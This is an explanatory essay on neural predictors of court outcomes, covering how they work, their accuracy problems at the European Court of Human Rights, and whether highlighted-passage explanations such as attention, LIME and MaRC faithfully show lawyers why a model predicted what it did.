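# Explaining neural predictions of legal outcomes to lawyers, and the role of case-based reasoning

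## What do neural predictors of court decisions do, and how do lawyers use them?

Legal judgment prediction uses a description of a case to forecast how a court will decide it. *The impact of data-driven legal technologies* (McBride) traces the use of machine learning for this task to Ejan Mackaay and Pierre Robillard in 1974. *Litigation Outcome Prediction, Access to Justice, and Legal Endogeneity* (Alexander, 2023) reports that they studied Canadian real estate tax disputes. They used k-nearest neighbours, which gives a new case the outcome of the decided cases most similar to it. In the 1990s, researchers applied neural networks to construction litigation.

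The purpose of predicting court decisions has changed. The earliest work covered in Ashley's *A Brief History of the Changing Roles of Case Prediction* (2019) used prediction to find borderline cases worth a scholar's attention, or to check whether a computer model of legal reasoning was reasonable. More recent systems predict an outcome directly from the text of a case rather than from its legally meaningful features. One such system is the neural predictor, a neural network (a long calculation with millions of adjustable numbers, called weights) trained on decided cases. It takes a text about a dispute and outputs the likely outcome.

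### From the facts of a case to a probability

*Neural Legal Judgment Prediction in English* (Chalkidis, Androutsopoulos and Aletras, 2019) presents several such predictors for the European Court of Human Rights (ECtHR), which hears complaints that a state has breached the European Convention on Human Rights. In one case in the paper, police officers beat the applicant for several hours. The applicant complained, and a forensic examination showed a concussion. The court found a violation of Article 3, which prohibits torture and inhuman or degrading treatment.

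The predictor receives only the facts, as a list of separate passages. The average training case has 43 of them and runs to about 2,400 words. The most accurate version in the study uses BERT, a network that Google researchers had already trained on a large body of general text, and it works in this order:

1. Software cuts each passage into wordpieces, which are whole words or fragments of words. "Concussion" may become two or three pieces.
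2. The network turns each piece into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and then adjusts that list in the light of the surrounding pieces. "Beat" in "officers beat the applicant" ends up with different numbers from "beat" in "his heart beat faster".
3. The network condenses each passage into one embedding. It handles the passages one at a time because BERT accepts at most 512 wordpieces, far fewer than a whole case needs.
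4. A further component, called attention, gives every passage a weight and adds the passages up. If *h*₁ to *h*ₙ are the embeddings of the passages and *a*₁ to *a*ₙ their weights, the embedding of the case is *h* = *a*₁*h*₁ + *a*₂*h*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*h*ₙ.
5. The output layer reduces *h* to a single score *z* and converts the score into a probability, *p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)). A score of 0 gives 50%, and a score of 1.27 gives 78%.

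For the harder task of saying which of 66 articles and protocols the state violated, the output layer produces a score for each.

Chalkidis and colleagues set the weights by training the model on 7,100 decided cases. For each case, the training program compares the predicted probability of a violation, *p*, with the court's decision and computes a penalty, which is −ln *p* if the court found a violation and −ln(1 − *p*) if it did not. A prediction of 78% gets a penalty of 0.25 if the court found a violation and 1.51 if it did not. The program then calculates which small change to each weight would lower the penalty, makes those changes and moves on. Training ends when the predictions stop improving on a separate set of 1,380 cases. A final 2,998 cases, all decided after the training cases, serve as the test.

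At no point does anyone tell the network what Article 3 requires. Facts go in, an outcome comes out, and the weights settle on whatever patterns in the wording go together with violations, legally relevant or otherwise. (Some of those patterns may come from the court itself, since courts often write up the facts when they already know the result.)

This kind of predictor is a fine-tuned classifier. Its developers took a network with general training and trained it further on examples of one task. It can only choose among outcomes they fixed in advance, whereas a language model, here meaning a system such as GPT, Gemini or Claude, can write text. The user types in the facts and a question, and the model produces an answer piece by piece, each piece a likely continuation of the text before it. It needs no special training on decided cases, and it gives reasons on request. Some researchers prompt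 it to answer as a syllogism, with a legal rule, the facts and a conclusion. If the answer contains a figure such as "78%", the model produced that figure in the same way as the words around it, not through an output layer fitted to the decisions of a particular court.

### What lawyers want predictions for

A client who asks whether to sue is asking for a forecast. Alexander gives several reasons why forecasts are hard: the law may be unclear, courts and officials have discretion, and people misjudge the facts or pick the wrong rule. People usually pay a lawyer for an estimate. Lawyers who work for profit also need estimates for themselves, because they build a portfolio of cases and have to balance the risky ones against the safe ones.

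Insurers use forecasts to assess claims early, and mediators use them to bring both sides to a realistic settlement, according to LawNext's *Legal Analytics Platform Pre/Dicta Expands Its Judicial Modeling* (2025). Litigation funders, who finance lawsuits in the hope of a return, use them to choose cases. Mustang Litigation Funding, for example, selects cases with a tool from the start-up Theo AI, as Bloomberg Law's *AI Is Disrupting Mass Torts With the Promise of Lower Costs* (2026) reports. Forecasts can also cover appeals. In *An Unprofitable Pretax Venture Can Still Be a Partnership*, the Canadian company Blue J predicted with 90% confidence that the US tax authority would lose an appeal over whether a business venture counted as a partnership.

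### Predicting from the merits, or from the judge and the law firm

The products that answer these questions use two different kinds of information. Some use the merits, meaning the facts of the dispute and the law that applies to them. An older Blue J product did this for tax. According to the company's *Classifiers, Case Finders, and Navigators*, the user answered about 20 preset questions on the client's situation and got back a predicted outcome, a confidence level and an explanation. The user could then change an answer to see how much it mattered. The company explained in Tax Notes that the weight of any one fact depended on the others. The lawyer turned the client's story into answers, so the software never had to find the relevant facts in a text.

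Newer tools take case documents as input. *How does Theo Ai work?*, from Legaltech Hub, reports that Theo AI's users supply the complaint and a statement of facts and receive a success rate and a range of recovery. The product uses GPT, Gemini and Claude, and each report cites the documents it drew on, the company told SiliconANGLE for *Legal AI startup Theo Ai lands $3.4M* (2025). The founders of Predict.Law, a similar tool for injury claims, presented it at Stanford as a replacement for hallway conversations and personal memory, according to Stanford Law School's summary of the talk, *Predict.Law* (2026). They said a lawyer uploads intake forms and medical records and ten seconds later receives a predicted award based on more than 20,000 earlier cases, with the similar ones identified.

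Other products use statistics about the people involved, the simplest of which are counts. LawNext's *New Judicial Analytics Product Predicts Motion Outcomes with Claimed 86.7% Accuracy* (2022) gives the example of a judge who decides 70% of summary judgment motions (requests to decide a case without a trial) for plaintiffs in intellectual property disputes. The lawyer must still guess what such a count means for the motion at hand. Pre/Dicta, a New York company, tries to predict the outcome of a particular motion with models trained on 15 million federal cases. The inputs include the judge's education, net worth and political affiliation, the size and industry of the parties, and the law firms on each side. Its chief executive, Dan Rabinowitz, told Axios, "We don't look at the law or the facts" (*AI tells lawyers how judges are likely to rule*, 2023). One reason he gave was that judges write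 opinions in fewer than 2% of cases, which leaves little legal reasoning to learn from.

Pre/Dicta's "Precedent Intelligence" can also show the earlier cases behind a forecast. These cases have a similar mix of judge, parties and lawyers, but may raise a different point of law. An accurate explanation of such a forecast would refer to where the judge went to law school and who represents the defendant. Such an explanation may well help a client decide where to file or whom to hire, but no lawyer can put it to the judge as an argument. Only a prediction based on the merits can have an explanation that also serves as a legal reason, and the rest of the discussion is about predictions of that kind.

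### How common prediction is in 2026

Survey results vary widely depending on what the surveys count. Lex Machina, which sells litigation analytics, surveyed 207 law firm professionals in 2026. Daily Journal's *Lawyers embrace litigation analytics but still rely on human judgment* (2026) reports that 86% of respondents in firms with more than 50 lawyers used such analytics, compared with 44% in smaller firms. In the company's first survey, in 2018, 38% of all respondents used them. But "analytics" includes plain counts of a judge's past rulings, and a seller's survey probably reaches people who already like the product.

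*Most In-House Litigation Teams Using Advanced AI, Despite Risks* (Basu, 2026) reports on a survey of more than 400 in-house lawyers by the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright. It found that 28% of their organisations used predictive analytics, the least popular AI tool for preventing litigation. General use of AI is far more common. In Law360's *What Attorneys Really Think About AI* (2026), 70% of law firm attorneys reported using it at least weekly, mainly for research, correspondence, and drafting and summarising documents.

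None of these surveys counts neural predictors that work from the facts of a case, and their share is likely small. McBride, writing around 2023, found very few commercial products that predicted judgments at all. One of the few was Blue J's, whose models each covered a specific tax issue. Its founder recalls in VentureBeat's *How AI tax startup Blue J torched its entire business model* that customers gave up on the product when their question fell outside those issues, and that revenue stuck at about $2 million a year. In 2023 the company launched a research tool built on language models. Blue J now describes itself as a tax research and advisory platform, and in November 2026 it raised US$176 million. Lawyers increasingly get predictions through general language models.

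### Precedents, issues and factors

We need some legal terms to ask whether a prediction makes sense legally. Suppose a tenant moves out and the landlord keeps the deposit because of a stained carpet.

A **precedent** is an earlier decided case used as a reason for deciding a new one. Suppose that last year a court made another landlord return a deposit even though the sun had faded the carpet. The tenant's lawyer will argue that the new case should end the same way. The landlord's lawyer will try to distinguish the precedent, which means arguing that a stain differs from fading in a way that matters.

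An **issue** is a legal question that must be settled to decide the claim. Here it is whether the damage goes beyond ordinary wear.

A **factor** is a recurring kind of fact that favours one side in this type of dispute. "The tenant reported the leak promptly" favours the tenant, and "the tenant kept a dog against the terms of the lease" favours the landlord. A factor seldom decides an issue alone. Precedents are useful because they show how courts resolved an issue when some factors favoured each side.

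Case-based reasoning means deciding or arguing about a new case by comparing it with earlier ones, which may differ from it considerably. Alexander discusses *Elisa B. v. Superior Court* (2005), in which the California Supreme Court had to decide whether a woman owed child support for twins her former partner had conceived by artificial insemination. No California court had faced the question. The judges compared the case with earlier disputes about non-biological fathers, non-biological mothers and a woman who had raised her half-brother as her son, and concluded that she had to pay. Alexander doubts that a prediction tool would have reached that result, because it reproduces the patterns of past outcomes and this claim fitted none of them.

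### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation of a prediction is *faithful* if it accurately describes what determined the model's output. It is *plausible* if an expert finds it convincing, whether or not it is faithful.

Suppose a neural predictor gives the tenant's claim a 78% chance of success. According to the case description, the tenant reported a leak within two days, and the Harbour Street advice centre prepared the claim. The centre accepts only strong claims, so its clients won nearly every case in the training data. Deleting the sentence about the leak leaves the prediction at 78%, but deleting the centre's name lowers it to 45%.

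A housing lawyer would then find "The tenant will probably win because she reported the leak promptly" a plausible explanation, even though the leak had no effect on the figure. The faithful explanation is "The tenant will probably win because the text names the Harbour Street centre", which the same lawyer would reject as a reason. This example is invented, but the problem is real. Alexander warns that a tool that uses the lawyer's identity as an input may be picking up that lawyer's skill at choosing strong cases.

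The plausible explanation may even be a sound justification, meaning a reason why the outcome is right in law, and the lawyer could use it in court. But it gives her no reason to trust the 78%, because the number would have been the same without it. Language models make this problem more pressing because they write fluent legal prose on demand. Medvedeva (2025), in *Law is ready for AI, but is AI ready for law?*, fears that without rigorous evaluation their reasoning will be "persuasive but legally empty".

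### A number with nothing behind it

Many predictors offer no explanation of either sort. Chalkidis and colleagues write that their models "provide no justification for their predictions". If a colleague told a lawyer that the claimant had a 78% chance of winning, she could ask which precedent the colleague had in mind, and answer that the tenant in that case had photographs of the carpet and hers does not. When a network gives her the same figure, she cannot tell whether it failed to account for the lack of photographs or gave too much weight to the advice centre, so she can only accept the figure or ignore it. Accepting a wrong figure is called over-reliance, while ignoring a correct one may mean turning away a client with a good claim.

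In a survey of 300 US law firms in early 2026, 62% of AI and innovation leaders thought that AI could predict case results accurately, with some limitations, while 17% thought it could not and 21% were unsure. But Bardash, in *Law Firms Are Using AI as Strategy Tool, Not for Reliable Forecasts*, reports that attorneys mostly use these predictions to corroborate their own thinking about strategy or to find holes in it. A percentage alone is little help in finding holes, because a lawyer who expected 40% and sees 78% can't tell from it why the two estimates differ.

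## Is an accurate prediction enough without reasons?

A lawyer who expected 40% and sees a prediction of 78% could decide that the reasons don't matter. If the predictor is right more often than she is, she can adopt its figure, just as people plan a weekend around a weather forecast without knowing meteorology. This makes sense only if the predictor's track record is as good as it looks and its success on past cases is a guide to her current one.

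### The record at the European Court of Human Rights

Most of the evidence on accuracy comes from the European Court of Human Rights (ECtHR), which publishes its judgments in a standard format. In 2016 Nikolaos Aletras and colleagues reported that they could predict its decisions with 79% accuracy, and journalists asked whether AI could replace judges. Pasquale and Cashwell (2018), in *Prediction, Persuasion, and the Jurisprudence of Behaviorism*, explain that the software took the 2,000 most frequent sequences of one to four words, ignored grammar, and grouped sequences that occur in similar contexts into "topics". A support vector machine (SVM), an older technique than today's neural networks, then gave the sequences and topics weights for or against a violation. The data consisted of 584 cases on three articles of the Convention. Half were violations, so guessing would have been right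 50% of the time.

Aletras and colleagues offered a limited explanation of their predictions by listing the words that counted most. One list for violations of the right to a fair trial, which includes "court", "applicant", "January" and "September", would be useless to a lawyer.

Medvedeva, Vols and Wieling repeated the experiment in 2020 with more cases and nine articles. They also removed the section of each judgment that contains the court's legal arguments, because it sometimes reveals the result. Average accuracy was 75%. When they trained the SVM on older cases and tested it on more recent ones, accuracy dropped to between 58% and 68%, and it was lower when the gap was longer. One reason they give is that the subject matter changes. Article 8, for instance, protects correspondence, which looked very different 40 years ago.

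Neural networks seemed to do better. The BERT-based predictor of Chalkidis and colleagues reached 82% in 2019. (This is an F-score, which takes account of both false alarms and missed cases.)

Chen (2018), in *Judicial Decisions of the European Court of Human Rights discussion*, objected that about 80% of the outcomes in an early version of the Medvedeva study's collection were violations, so always guessing "violation" would beat a model with 75% accuracy. The comparison is a little unfair, because the 75% was measured on equal numbers of violations and non-violations, where the same guess would be right only half the time. The models had clearly learned something. But the cases lawyers meet are not evenly split, and a lawyer who pays for a predictor will want to know how much more accurate it is than always guessing "violation".

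### Facts written after the decision

A more serious problem with these accuracy figures is that all of the predictors use the facts as the court set them out in its final judgment. By then the judges know how they will decide, so they may leave out facts that turned out not to matter and dwell on those that did. Pasquale and Cashwell compare this to "predicting" whether a judge had cereal for breakfast from a nutritional analysis of the food on the plate.

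Suppose an applicant complains that the police beat him. If the court finds a violation, the judgment may devote a full page to the medical report. If it finds none because he never reported his injuries, the facts will probably list the dates when he could have reported them. A model can learn that such lists go with "no violation" without learning anything about the law. Nobody knows before the decision which version of the facts the court will write.

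The wording of French judgments reveals their outcomes more openly. According to Zambrano's *The Judge Variable* (2025), the Cour de cassation, France's highest court for civil and criminal cases, typically introduces the appellant's argument with "alors selon le moyen que" when it rejects an appeal and "alors que" when it overturns the lower court. In 2017, Sulea and colleagues built predictors for this court that were right in 97% to 98.6% of cases, and Zambrano suspects that the predictors used such cues.

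Measuring the effect requires a text written before the decision, and the ECtHR provides one. For about 15% to 20% of applications, it sends the accused government a "communicated case", which summarises the applicant's account and asks the government questions about it, often years before the judgment. In *Automatic Judgement Forecasting for Pending Applications* (2021), Medvedeva, Üstun and colleagues took cases that had both a communicated case and a judgment, and trained three models on each kind of text. The models were an SVM; a hierarchical BERT, which reads a case passage by passage like the predictor of Chalkidis and colleagues; and LEGAL-BERT, a version of BERT with prior training on legal texts. The test cases always came from the year after the training cases. The table gives each model's share of correct predictions and, for comparison, the share from always predicting a violation.

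| Test year | Text the model read | SVM | Hierarchical BERT | LEGAL-BERT | Always "violation" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Facts in the final judgment | 78% | 84% | 87% | 60% |
| 2018 | Communicated case | 68% | 68% | 66% | 60% |
| 2019 | Facts in the final judgment | 79% | 92% | 90% | 58% |
| 2019 | Communicated case | 67% | 65% | 61% | 58% |
| 2020 | Facts in the final judgment | 62% | 56% | 57% | 67% |
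| 2020 | Communicated case | 65% | 62% | 60% | 67% |

In 2018 and 2019, the SVM's score drops by 10 to 12 percentage points with the earlier text. The neural models' scores drop by 16 to 29 points, and their advantage over the SVM disappears. That advantage seems to have come from something in the court's own write-up. The 2020 results are poor for both kinds of text, and Medvedeva and colleagues found no explanation for this. Always predicting a violation beats every model that year, but the researchers had trained the models on equal numbers of both outcomes, so the models could not benefit from violations being more common.

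Leakage accounts for only part of the gap. The final facts also hold more real information, because they draw on the government's reply and the court's investigation, while a communicated case contains only the applicant's side. The SVM did about as well when the researchers cut the final facts to the length of the communicated cases, so length does not explain the gap. The difference between leakage and real information hardly matters to a lawyer advising a client on whether to sue, because the lawyer has neither the court's hindsight nor the results of its investigation.

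In *JURI SAYS* (2020), Medvedeva, Xu and colleagues from the same research group presented a public website that retrained an SVM every month and compared its predictions from communicated cases with what the court decided. According to COHUBICOL's *JURI SAYS*, an assessment by a research project on computational law, accuracy was around 70% at first but fluctuated strongly. In mid-2022 the site reported accuracy of 58.3% for the past year and 35.5% for the past month. Always predicting a violation would have been right in 73.3% of the 30 most recent cases. The monthly result may be due to chance, because the court decides few such cases in a month, but chance is a less likely explanation for the yearly result.

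### Wrong answers in the test data

A model's accuracy score is only reliable if the test cases are labelled correctly. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) mainly studied whether lawyers accept the passages that a model relies on, but they also checked the data behind the 82% score of Chalkidis and colleagues. Of the 3,549 training cases marked "no violation", only 652 were correctly labelled. Another 2,612 were inadmissible, meaning that they did not meet the requirements for a ruling on the merits. Others were violations that the labelling software had missed because the court's conclusion did not contain the expected keywords. In the test set, only 382 of the 1,024 cases marked "no violation" were correctly labelled.

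For most of the "no violation" cases, the model was learning to recognise complaints that the court would not hear, for example because the applicant had filed too late. This is a different and possibly easier task than distinguishing violations from non-violations, so the 82% figure does not show how well the model makes that distinction.

Not everyone would count all 2,612 labels as errors. The court also declares some complaints inadmissible because they clearly have no merit, and Medvedeva and colleagues deliberately treated these as non-violations in their 2021 study, reasoning that they are just the more obvious non-violations. That reasoning doesn't apply to complaints rejected for missing a deadline. Chalkidis and colleagues released a later dataset in 2021 in which nearly all the labels are correct (726 of 762).

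This episode supports giving reasons with predictions. Any human rights lawyer would have noticed the mistake if the output had been "no violation, because the applicant missed the deadline". Without a reason, the prediction looked correct because it matched the label.

### How well do people predict?

A predictor's accuracy is best judged against a lawyer's, since even a modest record may be better than a lawyer's. *The CLC-UKET Dataset* (Xie, Steffek and colleagues, 2024) compares human and neural predictions for the UK Employment Tribunal, which decides disputes between employees and employers, and reports that the human predictions were more accurate. Two doctoral students who specialise in UK employment law read short summaries of the facts and claims in 1,371 cases and predicted whether the claimant would win, lose, partly win or get some other result. On average, they were right 69.3%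 of the time. T5, a neural network fine-tuned on 11,838 other cases, was right 62.4% of the time, and GPT-4, which had no special training for the task, about 54%. Always predicting that the claimant loses would have been right 45% of the time, slightly more often than a fine-tuned BERT was.

Many of the mistakes involved partial wins. If partial wins count as wins, the students were right in 81.2% of cases, T5 in 71.8% and GPT-4 in 67.5%.

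The students are a rough benchmark because they often disagreed with each other (agreement was 0.42, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement), and an experienced practitioner with the full file might do better. Some cases were also hard for anyone to predict from a summary. A claimant may win a preliminary ruling that she has a disability and later lose the discrimination claim, and Xie and colleagues note that neither people nor models could always tell which decision was coming. GPT-4 had extracted the summaries from the final judgments, so the summaries may reveal the outcome to both people and models.

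The figure for GPT-4 is of little use for judging the language models of late 2026, which are several generations ahead. It may even overstate GPT-4's ability, because the tribunal's judgments were public and some could have been in the model's training data. A fair test of a current model would use only disputes decided after its training data ends, and only texts written before the decision.

Legal Futures' *The robot judge* describes a 2004 comparison in which a statistical model correctly predicted 75% of US Supreme Court decisions and leading academics 59%. The academics could surely have given reasons for their predictions, but they might have done better by always predicting "reverse". Zambrano puts the accuracy of that strategy at 63%, since the court mostly takes cases in which it sees grounds for reversal. Being able to give good legal reasons evidently does not make someone a good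 forecaster. This is the best evidence for relying on the track record alone.

### Predicting the judge instead of the case

Some of what predictors learn is unrelated to the merits of a case. Medvedeva and colleagues trained a model on only the judges' surnames, and it predicted the outcome correctly in 65% of cases on average. Other models achieved similar accuracy with communicated cases, though the test sets were composed differently.

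Judges' surnames can help predict outcomes even if the judges' leanings don't decide the cases. The judge from the accused state always sits on the panel, so a surname can reveal which country is accused, and some countries violate particular rights far more often than others.

Zambrano looked for the influence of individual judges in 18,937 French appeal rulings on where children should live after their parents separate. French law gives judges wide discretion in these decisions. A language model extracted the facts of each case, and conventional machine learning predicted whether the child would live with the mother, the father or both. Zambrano trained separate models for 13 judges with at least 300 rulings each, and a general model on the other judges' rulings. The best single-judge model had an F-score of 92.85%, compared with 82.63% for the best general model. Zambrano concludes that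 the judge's identity measurably affects the outcome.

The detailed results are more mixed. The 92.85% comes from a test on 63 rulings, and the same judge's model scored 86.54% in a second run with a different mix of training examples. Seven of the 13 single-judge models did worse than the general model in the run that produced its 82.63%. But the single-judge models had only a small fraction of the general model's training data, so knowing the judge's habits probably does help.

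The effect looks stronger in asylum cases. In a study by Barale, Rovatsos and Bhuta that Zambrano summarises, the judge's identity and the date of the hearing predicted the outcome better than the legal grounds of the claim. When the researchers kept only the decisions of six judges who granted asylum either very often or very rarely, the model's F-score rose from 89.8% to 93.8%. The score rose because generous judges were easier to distinguish from strict ones, not because the model had learned more asylum law.

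A lawyer who sees only the percentage cannot know how much it depends on the judge. If the court reassigns the case, the figure may become useless, and she will not be able to tell from the screen.

### From a success rate to a particular case

Suppose researchers solved all these problems and built a predictor that was right 80% of the time when it predicted a violation. Bex and Prakken argue in *Can Predictive Justice Improve the Predictability and Consistency of Judicial Decision-Making?* that a judge would still not know how likely a violation is in the case before her. The 80% is the rate across all cases in which the model predicts a violation. It applies to a single case only if nothing else about that case is relevant.

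Their example is a man named Giovanni. If 80% of people with Italian first names are Italian, and we know only his first name, 80% is a sensible estimate of the chance that he is Italian. That estimate is no longer sensible if we also know that his surname is Dutch. A judge who has read the file always has this kind of further information about the case.

The prediction is arguably still evidence. Giovanni is more likely to be Italian than a man with the same surname named Jan, so the judge could start from 80% and adjust. But Bex and Prakken point out that she has no way of knowing how to combine the prediction with the particulars of the case. Similarly, without an explanation, the tenant's lawyer cannot tell whether to adjust the 78% for the missing photographs of the carpet.

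Bex and Prakken go further and argue that a judge should consider only the content of the explanation and ignore the fact that a model predicted the outcome. They compare the predictor to a law journal. A court may subscribe to a journal for its general quality, but a judge who reads an article in it should weigh the arguments rather than accept the conclusion because the journal is good. They doubted that predictors working from raw text could offer arguments to weigh, because such predictors could not produce legal grounds for their predictions. Language models now write legal reasons on request, but a judge would have to weigh those on their content too.

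Bex and Prakken concede that they would have no objection in principle to judges always following the predictor if research showed that this led to fewer mistakes than studying each case. The legal system would then aim for the fewest errors in the long run, much as a bank that grants thousands of loans can rely on statistics about groups of customers to minimize its overall losses, even if it treats some individuals unfairly. Judges would have to follow the predictor even against their own reading of the file, because making exceptions may undo the benefit. Most legal procedures would not allow this, because they aim at justice in the individual case.

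If every judge followed the predictor, its accuracy would rise to 100% without any decision getting better, and it is unclear how anyone would then notice its mistakes.

### Justification and cause

A faithful explanation would show the lawyer what caused the prediction, but Trevor Bench-Capon and Katie Atkinson, who have long worked on computer models of legal argument, hold that the law needs a justification instead.

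A judgment in favour of a tenant states the rule, the facts that satisfy it and the precedents that support this reading. An appeal court checks whether those reasons hold up, and later courts may follow them. The judgment does not describe what went on in the judge's brain, and even a perfect account of that would be of no use to either. The same is true of a complete account of the weights in a neural network. A success rate cannot replace reasons either. No court could rule for a claimant on the ground that 80% of similar claimants had won, because the losing party is entitled to know what was wrong with its own case.

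This view is convincing for anyone who has to defend an outcome, such as a judge writing a decision or an advocate preparing an argument. It is less helpful to someone deciding whether to believe a prediction, as the Harbour Street example showed. Networks can be accurate for the wrong reasons, and a lawyer needs to know what caused the prediction to find that out.

Legal realism, a school of thought influential in the first half of the twentieth century, holds that judges often decide on non-legal grounds, such as their politics or values, and supply the legal reasons afterwards. According to Pasquale and Cashwell, realists have long dismissed those reasons as "unconvincing fig leaves". A similar argument now appears in defences of opaque software. Christine Remington, an assistant attorney general in Wisconsin, said of the judge's head that "it's a black box, too". On this view, demanding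 legal reasons from a network holds it to a standard that human judges do not meet.

Aletras and colleagues thought their results gave legal realism some support, because the facts of a case predicted its outcome better than the court's legal reasoning did. Pasquale and Cashwell reply that the data were almost bound to show this. The court rejects the great majority of applications at the admissibility stage, largely on legal grounds, so the data left out the cases that the law alone decides. The custody and asylum studies are better evidence for the realists, since they compare judges who apply the same law.

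Even if realists are right about what causes decisions, courts still have to justify them. A judge must publish reasons for an important decision, and others can question those reasons in a way they cannot question her private motives or a network's weights. A judge who cannot find a respectable reason for the outcome she prefers also risks a successful appeal. Realism does undermine the hope that a predictor trained on judgments will learn the law from them. If personal leanings influence outcomes, the predictor will learn those too, which is another reason to ask what a prediction is based on.

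### When the odds are enough

A client deciding whether to settle does not have to justify her decision to a court. Suppose she is claiming £40,000, a trial would cost her £8,000 that she cannot recover, and the other side offers £20,000. If *p* is her probability of winning, going to trial is worth *p* × £40,000 − £8,000 on average, which is more than the offer if *p* is above 70%. At 78% she should refuse the offer, and at 60% she should take it. The calculation does not use the reasons for the prediction, so it makes no difference whether the 78% comes from the strength of her evidence or from the judge's habits. Branting (2020), in *Explanation in Hybrid, Two-Stage Models of Legal Prediction*, accepts that links between outcomes and particular judges or law firms can have strategic value in litigation.

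The calculation is reliable only if the predictor is calibrated, meaning that about 78% of the claims to which it gives a 78% chance of success succeed. None of the accuracy figures above shows that a predictor is calibrated, because it can pick the right winner in most cases and still be far too confident. A predictor that learned from facts written after the decision may well be overconfident about a client's first account of events.

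An insurer with thousands of similar claims can check the predictor's calibration against its own results, and the prediction errors will largely cancel out. Like Bex and Prakken's bank, it may need only a well-tested number. A single client has one case, and her lawyer usually knows things about it that the predictor does not, so the example of Giovanni's surname applies to her.

She may also want to do more than accept or refuse. Branting expects the most useful explanations for litigants to answer questions such as why the probability is so low and how they could raise it. If a missing document is keeping her at 60%, finding it could take her past the 70% at which a trial becomes worthwhile.

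## Do highlighted passages show lawyers why a model made its prediction?

A claimant with a predicted 60% chance of winning may want to know which parts of her story keep the figure down. The simplest explanation software can offer is her text with some passages shaded, darker where they counted more. Researchers call the shaded passages a rationale. Highlighting requires no legal knowledge from the developers, but it explains a prediction only if the model actually relied on the shaded passages. For the highlighting to help a lawyer, the lawyer must also be able to see how those passages bear on the outcome.

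### How software chooses the passages

Some predictors already contain numbers that look like an explanation. The ECtHR predictors described earlier give each passage an attention weight before adding the passages up, and software can highlight the passages in shades that match their weights. But a weight shows how much of a passage goes into the sum, not how the passage affects the result. Suppose a predictor reads three passages about a tenant's claim. Each passage has a score, which is positive if the passage favours the tenant, and contributes its weight times its score to the result.

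| Passage | Attention weight | Score | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dates of the tenancy | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.12 |
| The landlord refused to inspect the damage | 0.3 | 4.5 | 1.35 |
| The tenant owed a month's rent | 0.1 | −2.0 | −0.20 |

The contributions add up to 1.27, which the output layer converts to 78%. The dates are shaded darkest but hardly matter. The unpaid rent gets the same colour as the other passages, although it lowers the tenant's chances. Attention to single words is even harder to interpret, because the network has already mixed each word's numbers with those of its neighbours.

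Gradient methods instead measure how much a small change to the numbers that represent a word would alter the prediction. The calculation that adjusts a network's weights in training also gives this rate of change, called the gradient. The gradient can be misleading when the model is very confident. If five facts all point to a violation and the prediction is already 99%, a small change to any one of them barely alters the prediction, so all five seem unimportant.

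A method called integrated gradients deals with this by starting from a blank text, made up of padding markers without content, and moving towards the real text in small steps. If *x* is the real input, *b* the blank one and *F* the model's output, the score of the *i*-th number in the input is:

score*ᵢ* = (*xᵢ* − *bᵢ*) × (average gradient of *F* with respect to *xᵢ* on the way from *b* to *x*)

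The scores add up to the difference between the two predictions. If the prediction is 28% for the blank text and 78% for the real text, the scores total 50 percentage points. Words that count against the outcome get negative scores.

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) works without access to the network's internals. It repeatedly deletes random words from the text, records each new prediction, and fits a simple model in which every word adds or subtracts a fixed amount. Those amounts are the explanation, but they describe the simple model, which approximates the network only for texts close to this one. Branting warns that such explanations may mislead users about the actual basis of a prediction, and that this could raise due process questions.

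Software can also search for a rationale directly. Namazov and colleagues tested one such method, MaRC (Masked Rationale Creation), which gives each wordpiece a number λ between 0 and 1. At 1 the wordpiece stays as it is, at 0 a blank marker replaces it, and in between the network receives a blend of the wordpiece *x* and the marker *b*, λ*x* + (1 − λ)*b*. The program adjusts these numbers step by step, much as in training, but doesn't change the network. It searches for a selection that keeps the probability of the predicted outcome high when the network receives only the selected text, and low when it receives only the rest. It also favours short selections and connected stretches of text over scattered words.

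The other method in the study, ISR (instance-specific rationale extraction), chooses a technique separately for each case. It tries attention, several gradient methods, LIME and random scores, and keeps the passages that change the prediction most when masked.

### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

If a rationale is faithful, the model should make nearly the same prediction from the rationale alone and a very different one without it. Researchers call the first property sufficiency and the second comprehensiveness. Let *p*(full) be the probability that the model gives its predicted outcome after reading the whole text, *p*(rationale) the probability when it reads only the rationale, and *p*(rest) the probability when it reads everything else. Then:

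sufficiency = 1 − max(0, *p*(full) − *p*(rationale))

comprehensiveness = max(0, *p*(full) − *p*(rest))

Both measures run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. Because a model also gives some probability to the outcome when the text is blank, Namazov and colleagues rescale the results. If *D* = *p*(full) − *p*(blank) is the confidence that the text adds, the normalised versions are:

normalised sufficiency = (sufficiency − (1 − *D*)) / *D*

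normalised comprehensiveness = comprehensiveness / *D*

The model's 78% prediction for the tenant depended on the name of the Harbour Street advice centre rather than on her prompt report of a leak. If the model gives a blank text 28%, *D* is 0.50.

| Rationale | Prediction from the rationale alone | Prediction without it | Normalised sufficiency | Normalised comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
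| The centre's name | 70% | 45% | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| The report of the leak | 30% | 78% | 0.04 | 0 |

For the centre's name, sufficiency is 1 − 0.08 = 0.92 before rescaling, and comprehensiveness is 0.33. The measures correctly identify the name as the faithful explanation. The leak is the better legal reason, but that doesn't raise its scores, because the measures only test how passages affect the model's prediction.

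Namazov and colleagues applied these measures to a version of LEGAL-BERT that they had trained on ECtHR cases. After finding the label errors in older data, they had built a new collection, from which they used 1,573 cases with a violation and 1,573 without. The model reached an F-score of 0.77. The table gives their results for some of the methods, along with the model's F-score when given only the rationales and when given only the remaining text.

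| Method | Normalised sufficiency | Normalised comprehensiveness | F-score from rationales alone | F-score without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Attention | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| LIME | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| ISR | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| MaRC | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.44 |

MaRC has by far the best scores in the first two columns, as expected, because its search targets almost exactly what they measure. Attention and integrated gradients score no better in those columns than a random choice of words, which is worrying because both are common ways to produce highlights.

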